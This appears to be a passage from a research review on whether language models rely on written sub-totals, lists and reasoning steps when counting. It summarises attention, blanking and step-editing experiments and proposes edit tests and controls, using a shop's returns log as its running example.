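There is more evidence on the other gap in the table, a divided list with no request for sub-totals. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) took long sequences of numbers and replaced the separator after every sixteenth number with a line break, leaving the question unchanged. Their counting task was to count the 1s in a string of up to 512 0s and 1s.

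Across nine models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the line breaks raised average accuracy on this task from 42.7% to 76.7%. A step-by-step prompt without line breaks gave 41.2%. The line breaks helped without a request for sub-totals, whereas bars alone usually made the models that Hasani and colleagues tested perform worse.

Reply length probably explains much of the disagreement. Over all ten tasks in the study, replies averaged 3,375 tokens without line breaks and 2,823 with them. These models were not giving direct answers, so they had plenty of room to count line by line. Hasani and colleagues, by contrast, allowed only a final line in their total-only condition. The two sets of results are consistent if division helps mainly when the model can write down its working. A user might then gain more from dividing the input than from asking for sub-totals, because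 a model may count clearly separated parts one by one without being asked.

Sub-totals can't be the whole explanation. The largest gain among the artificial tasks, from 38.8% to 86.6%, came when the model had to find the position of the last 1 in a string. This task needs no sub-totals, but with 16 numbers on each line, a model can work out a position from the line number. On another counting task, which asked for the number of numerals in a mixed string, the line breaks made almost no difference (81.6% and 81.7%).

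Sun and colleagues explain the gains through attention. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well the two positions match. The weights for each position add up to 1. A line break attracts a high score, which makes the sum in the denominator larger, so the numbers on earlier lines get less weight. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model focuses more on the current line.

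The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion. Numbers on the current line have the same denominator as distant ones, so increasing it shrinks all their weights by the same factor and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Any sharper focus on the current line would have to come from changes in the scores. The researchers did measure less attention across line breaks, but a sharper focus and a larger denominator would each reduce it.

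Models need some ability to benefit from dividing the input. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with line breaks, and gains began at 4 billion. Line breaks raised the scores of a larger Qwen3 model from 71.4% to 90.2% in its reasoning version and from 57.3% to 72.1% in its ordinary version. Line breaks after every 8, 16 or 32 numbers gave similar results.

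### What newer models would need

The models in these experiments are no longer current, and nobody seems to have published results for Hasani and colleagues' four prompts on newer ones. The closest recent evidence covers only plain lists. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 126 versions of language models on lists of one repeated symbol, asking only for the count. They started at about 32 items and lengthened the lists until the average error reached 5% of the list's length.

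Every model failed once the lists were long enough, usually abruptly. Beyond its limit, a model tended to answer with a round number such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from it. Versions with reasoning often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but the lists they could count were only slightly longer, and sometimes shorter. The weak effect of steps on plain lists therefore also appears in newer models. Dai and Fan did not divide their lists into parts, so their results do not show whether the same reasoning would have worked better with visible groups.

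They also tested Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that Hasani and colleagues had used. Its first error came at 27 items. The researchers could read the count from its internal states up to that point, but not beyond it. Shifting the states of failed lists towards the value expected for the correct count did not reliably restore the right answer. This supports dividing the input into short parts, because a model can't recover a sub-total once it has lost it.

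The limit depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o correctly handled fewer than half of the plain lists of 81 or more items, with or without steps, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled more than 300 items in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* when it had room to write. A useful repeat on a model like Sonnet would need lists of several hundred items, with sub-totals required in both conditions and the input divided into parts in only one.

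## Whether the total is read from the written steps

The three views differ most on whether the total depends on the written sub-totals. If the model gets the shop's total from the written 7, 9 and 8, it should fail when those figures are removed, but removing them should matter much less if it gets the total straight from the log.

Hasani and colleagues swapped sub-totals between two replies and found evidence that the total depends on them, but vertical bars already divided their lists. Shan and colleagues used undivided passages. They removed either the items in the input or the steps the model had written, and checked which removal changed the total.

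### Counting records with and without written steps

The models had to count records scattered through essays by Paul Graham. Each record was one sentence giving a city's score in an audit, such as 86 for Seoul. A passage contained 1 to 20 records and was 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. Shan and colleagues made 12 comparisons. Ten compared the same model with its reasoning switched off and then on, and two compared an ordinary model with a separate reasoning version.

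The accuracy of direct answers fell quickly as the number of records grew. In the shortest passages, the median across the 12 comparisons was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy in every comparison, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Qwen3-8B went from 45% to 97% and Gemma-4-E4B from 29% to 79%.

These gains fit either of the first two views, because a reasoning model produces both useful text and many extra forward passes. The researchers therefore examined the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens.

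### One look at every record, or one record at a time

When the models answered directly, some attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once, just before the model produced the number. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval and score each head with

$$B = \frac{M e^{H}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $M$ is the share of the head's attention that falls on them, and $H$ is the entropy of that share, which is larger the more evenly the head divides it. Suppose that a head puts 60% of its attention on ten records. If it divides this evenly, $e^H$ is 10 and the score is 0.6. If it all goes to one record, $e^H$ is 1 and the score is 0.06.

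Switching off the 32 highest-scoring heads in Qwen at the moment of the answer changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count. Switching off the top six in Gemma at the same point changed it by an average of 24.7%. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed the answer by only 4% in Qwen and 6% in Gemma.

When a model wrote the records out first, some attention heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. In one of Qwen's reasoning traces, a single head gave that record about 90% of the attention it paid to all ten records. Switching off 128 such heads in Qwen raised the rate at which it failed to write the correct next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads. In Gemma, switching off six such heads raised the failure rate by 80 points, compared with 7 for random heads. Each of these increases was measured on only ten passages.

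This is good evidence that the model copies each listed item from its own place in the passage, which is the list's equivalent of local dependence. The totals were also wrong more often, but this is only weak evidence of reliance. The heads stayed off while the model finished its list and gave its answer, so the errors could have arisen at any point.

### Moving the model's place in the list

To find out how a model keeps track of a list without numbering it, Shan and colleagues copied internal states from one item to another. Suppose the model has just listed the third city, and the researchers overwrite the states at that item with those from the fourth item of a longer list for the same records. If the states record the model's position in the list, the model should skip the fourth city and write the fifth.

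With a plain bulleted list, Qwen skipped ahead in 25 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. Neither skipped ahead when the researchers put back the item's own states. After a successful skip, the models nearly always continued correctly, which in this example meant writing the sixth city. Copying states from an earlier item usually made the model repeat the city it had just written. Results for unnumbered reasoning traces were similar.

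The researchers interpret these states as an internal counter, but the states at an item also contain the city's name. A model can use the name it has just written, such as "Seoul", to find the next record without tracking how many came before. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied states carry both the record's content and the model's progress. States that only marked the model's place in the list would produce the same skips when copied, but would not give the model a number to report at the end.

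### Removing the passage or the list

The experiment closest to a sub-total prompt switched off the reasoning mode and instead told the model to list every record once, in passage order, on lines such as "- Seoul: 86". The model then had to "report the number listed" as the total, with no other text. Qwen almost always did this, but Gemma met every requirement, including a complete, correctly ordered list and a correct total, on only 229 of 300 passages.

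To test whether the model relied on the written list for its total, Shan and colleagues took 100 passages, ten for each count from 1 to 10. They ran each passage and its finished list through the model again and had it write only the total. In one condition, they set the internal states at every record to zero, both at the input and after each layer. In another, they did the same to the whole list, so the words stayed in their positions but the model could get no information from them. They repeated the test with ordinary reasoning traces.

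| Correct totals out of 100 | Nothing blanked | Records blanked | Written steps blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, bulleted list | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning trace | 97 | 97 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, bulleted list | 79 | 62 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning trace | 70 | 70 | 15 |

Blanking the records is the more informative condition. The zeros applied at every layer, so the records could not pass anything to the states of the list either, and the model had to work from the list's own text. Qwen still got 91 totals right, which is hard to explain if the list is only filler. It can therefore produce the total from what it has written, without a running count left over from its first reading of the passage.

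The prompt makes this result more likely because it defines the total as the number of items listed. A user who asks how many returns are in a log has not told the model to count the lines it wrote. A stricter test would ask for a list and then for the number of records in the passage.

### Why the passage still matters

With a bulleted list, blanking the records reduced Qwen's correct totals by nine and Gemma's by 17. With a reasoning trace, it reduced neither. This is probably because reasoning traces often number the records as they go, and may state the count before the visible answer, so the model only has to copy a figure. The bulleted list contains no count, so the model has to work one out at the end, and it can use the passage as well as the list.

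The list is the easier source because its items are together in a regular format just before the total, while the records are scattered through 10,000 tokens of essays. But the heads that collect records for a direct answer are still part of the model, and they may contribute even when a list is available. If the two sources usually agree, using both does no harm, and removing one leaves the model with a weaker signal.

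Some of the loss may instead come from the zeros themselves. A blanked position can still receive attention while contributing nothing, which could disturb the count. Zeroing the records did no harm in the reasoning traces, which is some evidence against a general disturbance. However, a disturbance that would spoil the counting of ten lines may still leave the model able to copy a printed figure.

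### What blanking can't separate

No real text produces internal states that are zero at every layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's states outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is misleading if the altered states activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the model never normally uses.

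Blanking the list may have disrupted Qwen to some extent. Every record in the passage was still available, so the model could in principle have counted them directly. In a separate set of passages of the same length, with one to five records each, Qwen's direct answers were right 87% of the time. Half the passages in the blanking test had one to five records, so direct counting should have given at least 43 correct totals out of 100, even if it failed on all the others. Qwen got 12, about as many as it would get by always giving the same number from 1 to 10.

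Either Qwen stops counting the records in the passage once it has written a list, which would be strong reliance on the list, or the zeros stopped it from counting, which would be an artefact. A blank list might also look like an empty one, in which case 0 would be a sensible reply to "report the number listed" but wrong for every passage. Gemma's result needs no such explanation. It got 30 totals right, close to the minimum of 31 predicted from its direct answers, which were right on 63% of the passages with one to five records.

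Blanking can also understate how much a model relies on its written list, because the blanked list keeps its length. Shan and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to list certain characters from a text and then count them. Blanking those characters in the input left its accuracy at 95%, and blanking its list lowered accuracy only to 59%. A second transformer, trained to answer without a list, reached 21%. Each listed character added two tokens, so the first model may have inferred the count from the blanked list's length.

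Blanking the lines removes both their content and any count stored there, so the test can't show whether the model counts the lines at the end or reads a running count from the last one. When the model writes a sub-total, an experimenter can edit that figure instead.

### A list of items is not a set of sub-totals

For the shop's log, a list and a set of sub-totals divide the work differently.

| | List of items | Sub-totals |
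|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | 24 lines, one per return | 7, 9 and 8 |
| What it must do before each entry | Find the next return | Count a whole day |
| What remains for the total | Counting the lines | Adding the figures |
| Effect of leaving out one entry | The total is off by 1 | The total is off by 7, 8 or 9 |

A list is a cleaner copy of the input. The model still has to count at the end, but it can count 24 lines instead of searching through the original text. Evidence that it uses the list therefore shows that a model will work from such a copy, but not that it will use a sub-total such as 9 in place of the nine returns under Tuesday.

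A list of every item grows with the input, but a prompt for three daily sub-totals adds only three numbers however many items there are. Results on enumeration therefore don't test the hardest part of a sub-total prompt, which is counting each day's items without writing them out.

It isn't obvious whether a model should rely more on written sub-totals or on a written list. Adding three sub-totals is easier than counting 24 lines, so the model might rely more on the sub-totals. But a list contains everything needed to check the count, while a doubtful sub-total of 9 can only be checked against the log.

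A prompt can combine the formats by asking for each day's returns, then that day's figure, and finally the total. The total then relies on the written steps only if each day's figure comes from the list above it and the total comes from the day figures. The blanking experiment is relevant to the first condition, and the swap between divided lists to the second.

A model may not take its total from the list it has written, even when the list is complete. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to list the objects in pictures and state how many there were. In replies that gave the list first, the number of objects listed was off by an average of 0.04 for GPT-6.1 and 0.02 for Sonnet, while the stated total was off by an average of 7.78 and 10.48.

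The order of writing made surprisingly little difference. When the models stated a count for each type of object before writing the list, they could not have read the counts from it, and counting from the list instead removed about 76% of GPT-6.1's error and 78% of Sonnet's. When the list came first, counting from it still removed 84% and 71%. If the models had relied on the list once they had it, their stated counts should have been nearly as accurate as counts taken from it.

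On two sets of pictures with a single type of object, averaging 6 and 44 objects per picture, the stated total was not significantly worse than the list. The gap appeared with long lists covering several types. In those cases, the models may have estimated the total from the picture or miscounted the list. Either could happen to the shop if it asks for damaged goods and wrong sizes in one long list. Writing a sub-total after each short group might reduce miscounting, although the study did not test this.

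### When the answer attends to written counts

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) studied traces that contain counts. They showed seven models a sequence of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model might count 11 E's and 9 H's and then answer "E". These counts resemble the shop's figures for damaged goods and wrong sizes more than its daily sub-totals, and the model has to compare them rather than add them.

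At the last letter, each model answered either directly or after a reasoning trace, from the same conversation. Direct answers were mostly no better than guesses, judged by the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. To see which letters had influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $y$ is the model's preference for one target letter over the other and $b$ is a constant. The value of $x_i$ is 1 if that target appeared at position $i$, −1 if the other one did, and 0 for any other letter. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight $w_i$.

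When the model answered directly, the last few letters had far more weight than the rest. When it reasoned first, the weights were nearly equal. Yet in both cases, the model attended mostly to the first and last letters at the moment of answering. After reasoning, the middle letters must therefore have affected the answer indirectly, and the written counts are an obvious candidate for how.

The traces fit this explanation. In trials the researchers selected as illustrations, the model went back over the letters, wrote out counts, and directed part of its final attention to those counts and to its written conclusions. Most of the other trials they inspected looked similar. The model also used many more reasoning tokens when there were more letters, as expected if it was counting them again.

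But attention to the counts doesn't establish that the model used them. A head's output is

$$o = \sum_j A_j v_j$$

where $A_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the information that the head takes from there. A large $A_j$ has little effect if $v_j$ contains nothing relevant, or if later layers ignore what the head passes on. Models often attend strongly to the first token of a text whatever it says, which is one reason why Xue and colleagues are cautious about the peak at the first letter.

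By the time the model answers, its trace may also already say that E is more frequent, so it can copy the "E" without using the 11 and the 9. The counts could still have determined that conclusion, but attention from the final answer can't show whether they did. Xue and colleagues also did not test whether the models had kept a running count as they read the letters, so the reasoning may have helped the models use a count they already had. The researchers propose altering the written counts, or blocking attention to them, to see whether the answer changes.

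### When the model miscounts

A model's own mistakes provide some evidence without any intervention. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models estimated a proportion by pooling earlier observations with later ones. They either received the earlier counts in a summary or had to tally them from a record, and they wrote the counts in their reasoning traces before answering. These counts are much like sub-totals, because each covers one body of evidence and the model then combines them.

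Counting was the weak step. When the models had to count a record of 64 observations, 64% to 79% of their answers matched the correct pooled proportion, compared with 94% to 99% when they had the summary. When the written counts implied a different answer from the true counts, Qwen3.8-27B followed its written counts in 179 of 183 traces, and Qwen3-32B did so in 33 of 38. So these models were not answering from a separate, correct count of the record.

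This is closer to a test of sub-totals than the bulleted lists are, and the agreement is striking. But a miscount could affect the written figure and the answer separately. If a model's internal states hold 30 when the true count is 31, it may write "30" and use the internal 30 for its answer without reading the text. The model's own errors can't rule this out, because the text and the internal states may be wrong in the same way.

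## How to test whether the sub-totals are used

An experimenter can change the printed sub-total, without changing the log, to test whether the model bases its total on that sub-total or on a matching internal count. The test only requires a model that can continue a partly written reply, though some commercial services don't allow this.

### Changing a written sub-total

The edit test for reliance has five steps.

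1. Collect replies in which every sub-total and the total are correct.
2. Cut each reply off just before the total.
3. Change one sub-total, for example from 9 to 12, everywhere it appears in the reply.
4. Let the model continue, and record the total it writes.
5. Let it continue from the unedited text as well, to see how often it adds correctly.

If the model adds up the figures it has written, changing the 9 to a 12 should move the total from 24 to 27. The score divides the change in the total by the change in the sub-total:

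$$R = \frac{y^* - y}{m^* - m}$$

where $m$ and $m^*$ are the original and edited sub-totals, and $y$ and $y^*$ are the totals that the model writes after the original and edited text. A total of 27 scores $3/3 = 1$, and a total of 24 scores 0.

Suppose that an experimenter adds 3 to one sub-total in each of 100 replies and gets these invented results:

| Change in the total | Replies | Score of each |
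|---|---|---|
| +3 | 60 | 1 |
| None | 28 | 0 |
| +2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| +4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| +10 | 2 | 3.33 |

The average score is 0.76, but only 60 totals moved by exactly 3. The two that rose by 10, perhaps through a mistake in carrying, add almost as much to the average as seven totals that moved correctly. The experimenter should therefore report how many totals moved by each amount. With 100 replies, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points.

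If the model adds unedited sub-totals correctly 96% of the time, addition errors should produce about four odd totals. There are 12, so the edit may have confused the model in some replies. Addition errors can't explain the 28 unchanged totals, because a wrong sum would rarely match the log's count.

The model should continue the same reply after the experimenter edits the figures. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that if the experimenter instead shows it the edited figures and asks for the total in a new turn, the model can recalculate the answer from the log.

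Editing every copy of the sub-total is just as important. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) edited 256 reasoning traces, all in one fixed format, in which GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace contains 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541, so 511 appears twice. The next sum changed to match the edit in 9.4% of traces when they edited only the first copy, 21.1% when they edited only the second, and 100% when they edited both.

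A reply to the shop might give Tuesday's figure twice, first as "Tuesday: 9" and later in "7 + 9 + 8". If the experimenter changes only one of these, the model can still get the original figure from the other, so it can look as if it doesn't use its written figures even when it depends on them entirely. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

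### Changing the items in one part

To test local dependence, the experimenter edits the log and has the model write a new reply. If the experimenter adds three returns under Tuesday, a model that counts each day separately should raise the Tuesday figure by 3 and leave the others unchanged, while a model that splits an overall guess evenly would raise each figure by about 1.

| Average change after adding three Tuesday lines (invented) | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
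|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| An even split of a guess | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A mixed result | +0.2 | +2.5 | +0.3 |

Some of the change in the last row could be noise. To measure the noise, the experimenter can reword three Tuesday lines without adding any, so that the counts stay the same, and see how much the figures change.

Adding lines also makes the log longer, which could affect every count. Moving three lines from Tuesday to Wednesday instead changes the correct figures to 7, 6 and 11 but keeps the total and the length of the log the same. A model that guesses a total of 24 and splits it evenly should still report 8, 8 and 8.

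Edits to Wednesday's lines are worth including even if the shop cares mainly about Monday, because a guess at the total can affect the first sub-total as easily as a later one.

### Sub-totals fitted to a guess

An early edit can distinguish all three routes to the total. The experimenter changes Monday's figure from 7 to 10 as soon as the model has written it, then lets the model write the rest.

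| Tuesday | Wednesday | Total | Route it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 27 | Sub-total route |
| 9 | 8 | 24 | Direct route |
| 9 | 5 | 24 | Fitted route |

In the last row, the model has lowered Wednesday's figure to match its guess at the total. Kang and colleagues saw similar compensation in addition. After an edit changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, one continuation subtracted 325 and reached the correct answer, 427. But a model may compensate only because it has detected a planted error, so the early edit can't show that it normally adjusts its figures to fit a guess.

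The errors in unedited replies provide a second test. The test is an inference from a standard identity about variances, not a published method. Let $e_i$ be the printed sub-total for part $i$ minus the true count. Over many logs with three parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction, negative if they tend to go in opposite directions, and zero if they are independent.

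Suppose the error in each of three sub-totals has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the sum of the sub-totals should have an error variance of 3. If the experimenter measures 0.5 instead, the three covariances must add up to −1.25, an average of about −0.42 per pair. This means that when one sub-total is too high, the others tend to be too low, as they would be if the model had adjusted them to fit a fairly accurate guess at the total.

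The experimenter should add up the printed sub-totals instead of using the printed total. A model that estimates the total directly could print an accurate total below three independent, inaccurate counts, and it would look as if the errors in the counts had cancelled out.

Shared bias instead raises the variance of the sum. If the model overlooks returns that staff have labelled "exchange", it will undercount all three days in logs with many exchanges. With a covariance of 0.5 for each pair of days, the variance rises from 3 to 6. Shared bias and fitting can also offset each other and give a variance close to 3, which would look like independence.

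Counting the same days in separate calls gives a better baseline than assuming independence. In separate calls, the model can't adjust one day's count to fit the others, but it will still misread the exchanges. If the variance of the sum is 6 in separate calls and 3 in a single reply, and the individual counts are equally accurate in both, the model is probably adjusting some counts to fit the others in the single reply.

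Errors in the sub-totals also cancel when the model assigns an item to the wrong part. If it counts Tuesday's last return under Wednesday, Tuesday's sub-total is 1 too low and Wednesday's is 1 too high, even though the model hasn't adjusted either to fit a total. Such mistakes mainly affect neighbouring parts, and clear headings should make them rarer. If the model instead adjusted the last sub-total to fit a total, the error in that sub-total would offset the sum of all the earlier errors.

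The test needs a model that gets some sub-totals wrong, because there is almost no variance to analyse if nearly all of them are correct. The test also fails to detect sub-totals that the model fitted to a poor guess at the total, because their sum is as inaccurate as the guess.

### Controls

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, proposes comparing a direct answer with several kinds of written steps on the same item. These are the model's own steps, correct steps that the experimenter supplies, steps with a minimal error, and irrelevant text of the same length. For sub-totals, separate calls are a useful addition. Here are invented results for a set of long logs:

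| What comes before the total | Correct totals (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a direct answer) | 40 |
| Filler as long as the sub-totals | 43 |
| Sub-totals from another log | 15 |
| The model's own sub-totals | 78 |
| Correct sub-totals, supplied | 96 |
| Counts from separate calls, added by code | 84 |

Sub-totals raise accuracy by 38 points and filler by only 3, so extra forward passes explain little of the gain. The type of filler matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the reasoning with a single ellipsis, following evidence that filler gives more reliable measurements when it doesn't repeat, but this also removes most of the extra positions. Irrelevant prose as long as the sub-totals keeps those positions without a long row of dots.

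Irrelevant figures should have a different sum from the correct ones. If the experimenter only shuffles the shop's figures into 9, 7 and 8, they still add up to 24, so the total can't show whether the model used them. Shuffling can still show whether a mismatch with the log causes errors, since any total other than 24 would be wrong. In the invented results, figures from another log reduce accuracy from 40% to 15%, which suggests that the model often uses them even when they are wrong.

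The model gets 22% of totals wrong with its own sub-totals, but only 4% wrong when the experimenter supplies correct ones. Wrong sub-totals account for about 18 of the 22 points, and addition mistakes account for the rest. Since the model adds correctly 96% of the time, its own sub-totals must add up to the right total in about 81% of replies (78 divided by 0.96). Sub-totals from separate calls do so 84% of the time, so keeping the whole log in view lowers that rate by about 3 points.

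Models can use correct steps they didn't write. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning. As little as 20% of it significantly improved the weaker models' results on competition mathematics. However, a mathematical insight can make a whole problem easy, whereas a model given Monday's count still has to count Tuesday and Wednesday.

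The experimenter should run all of these conditions with reasoning switched off, so that no hidden trace can supply the total.

### Early tests of written reasoning

The edit test is a narrower version of experiments on free-form chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short, planted a mistake in it and let the model continue, replaced it with dots, or reworded it.

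Using dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so its benefit did not seem to depend on information hidden in its phrasing.

Results of the truncation and planted-mistake tests varied widely between question sets. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the model relied on its reasoning also had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the model relied on it more than on any set except algebra. A sub-total prompt may therefore lead the model to use the sub-totals to reach its total even if accuracy doesn't improve.

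In a separate experiment, Lanham and colleagues had models of different sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. In one reply, a model adds eight numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, which are effectively sub-totals, and then gives 492. The researchers compared only the answers with and without written reasoning, and found that the reasoning made less difference for larger models and easier sums. They did not change a sub-total, such as the 140, to see whether the total changed.

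In one multiple-choice example, a planted mistake led to 6%, which was not an option, so the model chose 4.67% as the nearest. With a sum, the experimenter can calculate exactly what total an edited sub-total implies.

### Newer edits to checklists and single steps

The chemistry-grading task used by Somov and colleagues is the closest published match to the edit test. The researchers flip some of the six to eight true-or-false items on the model's checklist, then prompt the model for a new grade. In a comparison task, the model traces a short computer program step by step, and the researchers change a variable's value in the trace.

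The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the written steps before and after the researchers edited those steps. The last row is the average of all 12 models tested.

| Model | Grade, before | Grade, after | Program, before | Program, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 36 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85 | 86 | 66 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 60 | 47 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 83 | 74 | 17 |
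| All 12 models | 63 | 58 | 46 | 30 |

Somov and colleagues focus on how often a model is consistent both before and after an edit. On the grading task, Qwen3 32B was consistent both times in 75% of cases, 10 points below its consistency before the edit. Somov and colleagues treat such gaps as a sign of fragile reliance, but ordinary adding mistakes could explain this whole gap. If the model made independent mistakes at the rates in the table, it would be consistent both times in about 73% of cases (0.85 × 0.86).

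The grading results are better evidence that models rely on the checklist than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. Across the 12 models, grades matched the edited checklist almost as often as the original. Grading directly from the student's answer was right only 27% of the time on average, so direct grading can't explain the higher match rates. The program results are quite different. A capable model can run the program from its source code and ignore the edited trace, much as a model could count a short log directly.

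To separate ignored edits from bad arithmetic, Somov and colleagues had the model pass its checklist to a tool that calculated the grade. This nearly closed the gap for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the grading task, telling the model to trust the checklist over everything else raised the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B was consistent both times from 52% to 63%, but lowered that share from 27% to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B.

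Models followed edits that made a correct checklist wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. But the two groups contain different questions, because a correction was possible only where the model had made a mistake. In the shop's case, correcting a miscounted 10 to 9 is a weak test, since a model that counts directly from the log would also print 24.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score every step of a long chain of thought. They make small changes to the numbers in one step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then average the sizes of the two effects.

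On a mathematics benchmark, changing a step had almost no effect in nearly 60% of cases for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and many may have repeated a figure that appeared elsewhere, like the two copies of 511. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, accuracy stayed much the same.

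This score suits sums poorly. If the model fully relies on the shop's 9, changing it while the 7 and 8 are intact removes all confidence in 24, an effect of 1. When the 7 and 8 are altered as well, restoring only the 9 can't restore that confidence, so the second effect is 0. The 9 would therefore score only 0.5, even though the model relies on it fully.

### When the model repairs a planted error

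Kang and colleagues also planted errors and let GPT-OSS-20B write the rest of its reasoning freely. Two people classified 60 of the continuations, and a language model classified all 3,072.

| What the model did | People (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Carried the error through to its answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added a step that led back to the correct answer | 10.0 | 15.7 |
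| Reasoned with the error, then gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

If an edit test recorded only the final answer, only the second row would score above 0. Yet the planted 12 has clearly affected a model that writes "Wait, Tuesday has nine returns", and that model may well use its own sub-totals when they agree with the log. Kang and colleagues criticise the planted-mistake test of Lanham and colleagues for this reason.

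If the model must print only the total after the edit, it can't visibly correct the error. If it writes more, the experimenter should classify its replies, but some distinctions depend heavily on the classifier's instructions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the share of correct continuations classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the instructions. Agreement was far higher on whether the model ended with a wrong answer.

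An inserted sub-total can also be one the model would never have written. One remedy is to sample many replies to the same log and insert a wrong sub-total that the model sometimes writes. If it occasionally gives 10 for Tuesday, inserting 10 is more natural than inserting 12.

Truncation avoids inserted text altogether. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are missing. Suppose that the model gives 24 a probability of 0.96 after all three sub-totals, but only 0.24 after Monday's alone. The score for stopping before Tuesday is then

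$$\ln 0.96 - \ln 0.24 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A score near 0 would mean that the model could already give the total without the last two figures. A high score is harder to interpret, because truncation removes the forward passes along with the figures.

### What internal access adds

An experimenter with access to a model's internal states can detect some repairs that never appear in the text. Kang and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's attention patterns on ordinary traces and imposed them while the model processed an edited one. The next sum then followed the edit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when the attention patterns could change. Imposing patterns from other edited traces gave only 14.7%, so fixing the attention does not by itself explain the increase.

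This suggests that the model relied on the step until the edit shifted its attention elsewhere. A low score on the text-only test can therefore understate how much a model relies on its figures in normal use. The evidence comes from one step in a simple addition task, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Imposing attention from a different problem is also an artificial intervention.

Activation patching can show whether the model uses the printed sub-total or something stored alongside it. When the experimenter changes 9 to 12 in the text, the model can still recompute the true count from the log and store it at that position. Patching replaces the stored information as well. If the total changes after patching but not after a text edit, the model is probably using a stored count rather than the printed one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) similarly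 distinguishes a step's wording from the underlying computation, and scores a step by how much the answer depends on that computation.

Researchers have had mixed results when trying to turn reliance on and off. Zhao and colleagues report that adding a particular direction to the internal states at a step can make a model use a step it would otherwise have ignored. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* added different directions while the model wrote its continuation, but they did not make the model follow an error it had silently bypassed. The two studies used different models and intervened at different places, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

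### Choosing logs of the right difficulty

The result of an edit test depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* planted numerical errors in reasoning that had originally led to correct answers, then gave it to Gemma 2 9B. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The size of the error hardly mattered. On object-counting questions, the model was wrong in 16.2% of cases, but the study did not check whether its wrong counts were the ones the edits implied.

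A model that ignores its sub-totals on the shop's 24-line log may therefore depend on them for a log of 300 lines. One could test this with increasingly long logs, keeping each part short enough to count, and check whether the score rises once the model's totals become unreliable without sub-totals.

The sub-totals can also be too easy. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* found that its small fine-tuned model often ignored an edited value when the next step was to multiply by 0 or 1, because it could copy the answer without calculating. So a day with no returns, or only one, would be a poor choice for an edit.

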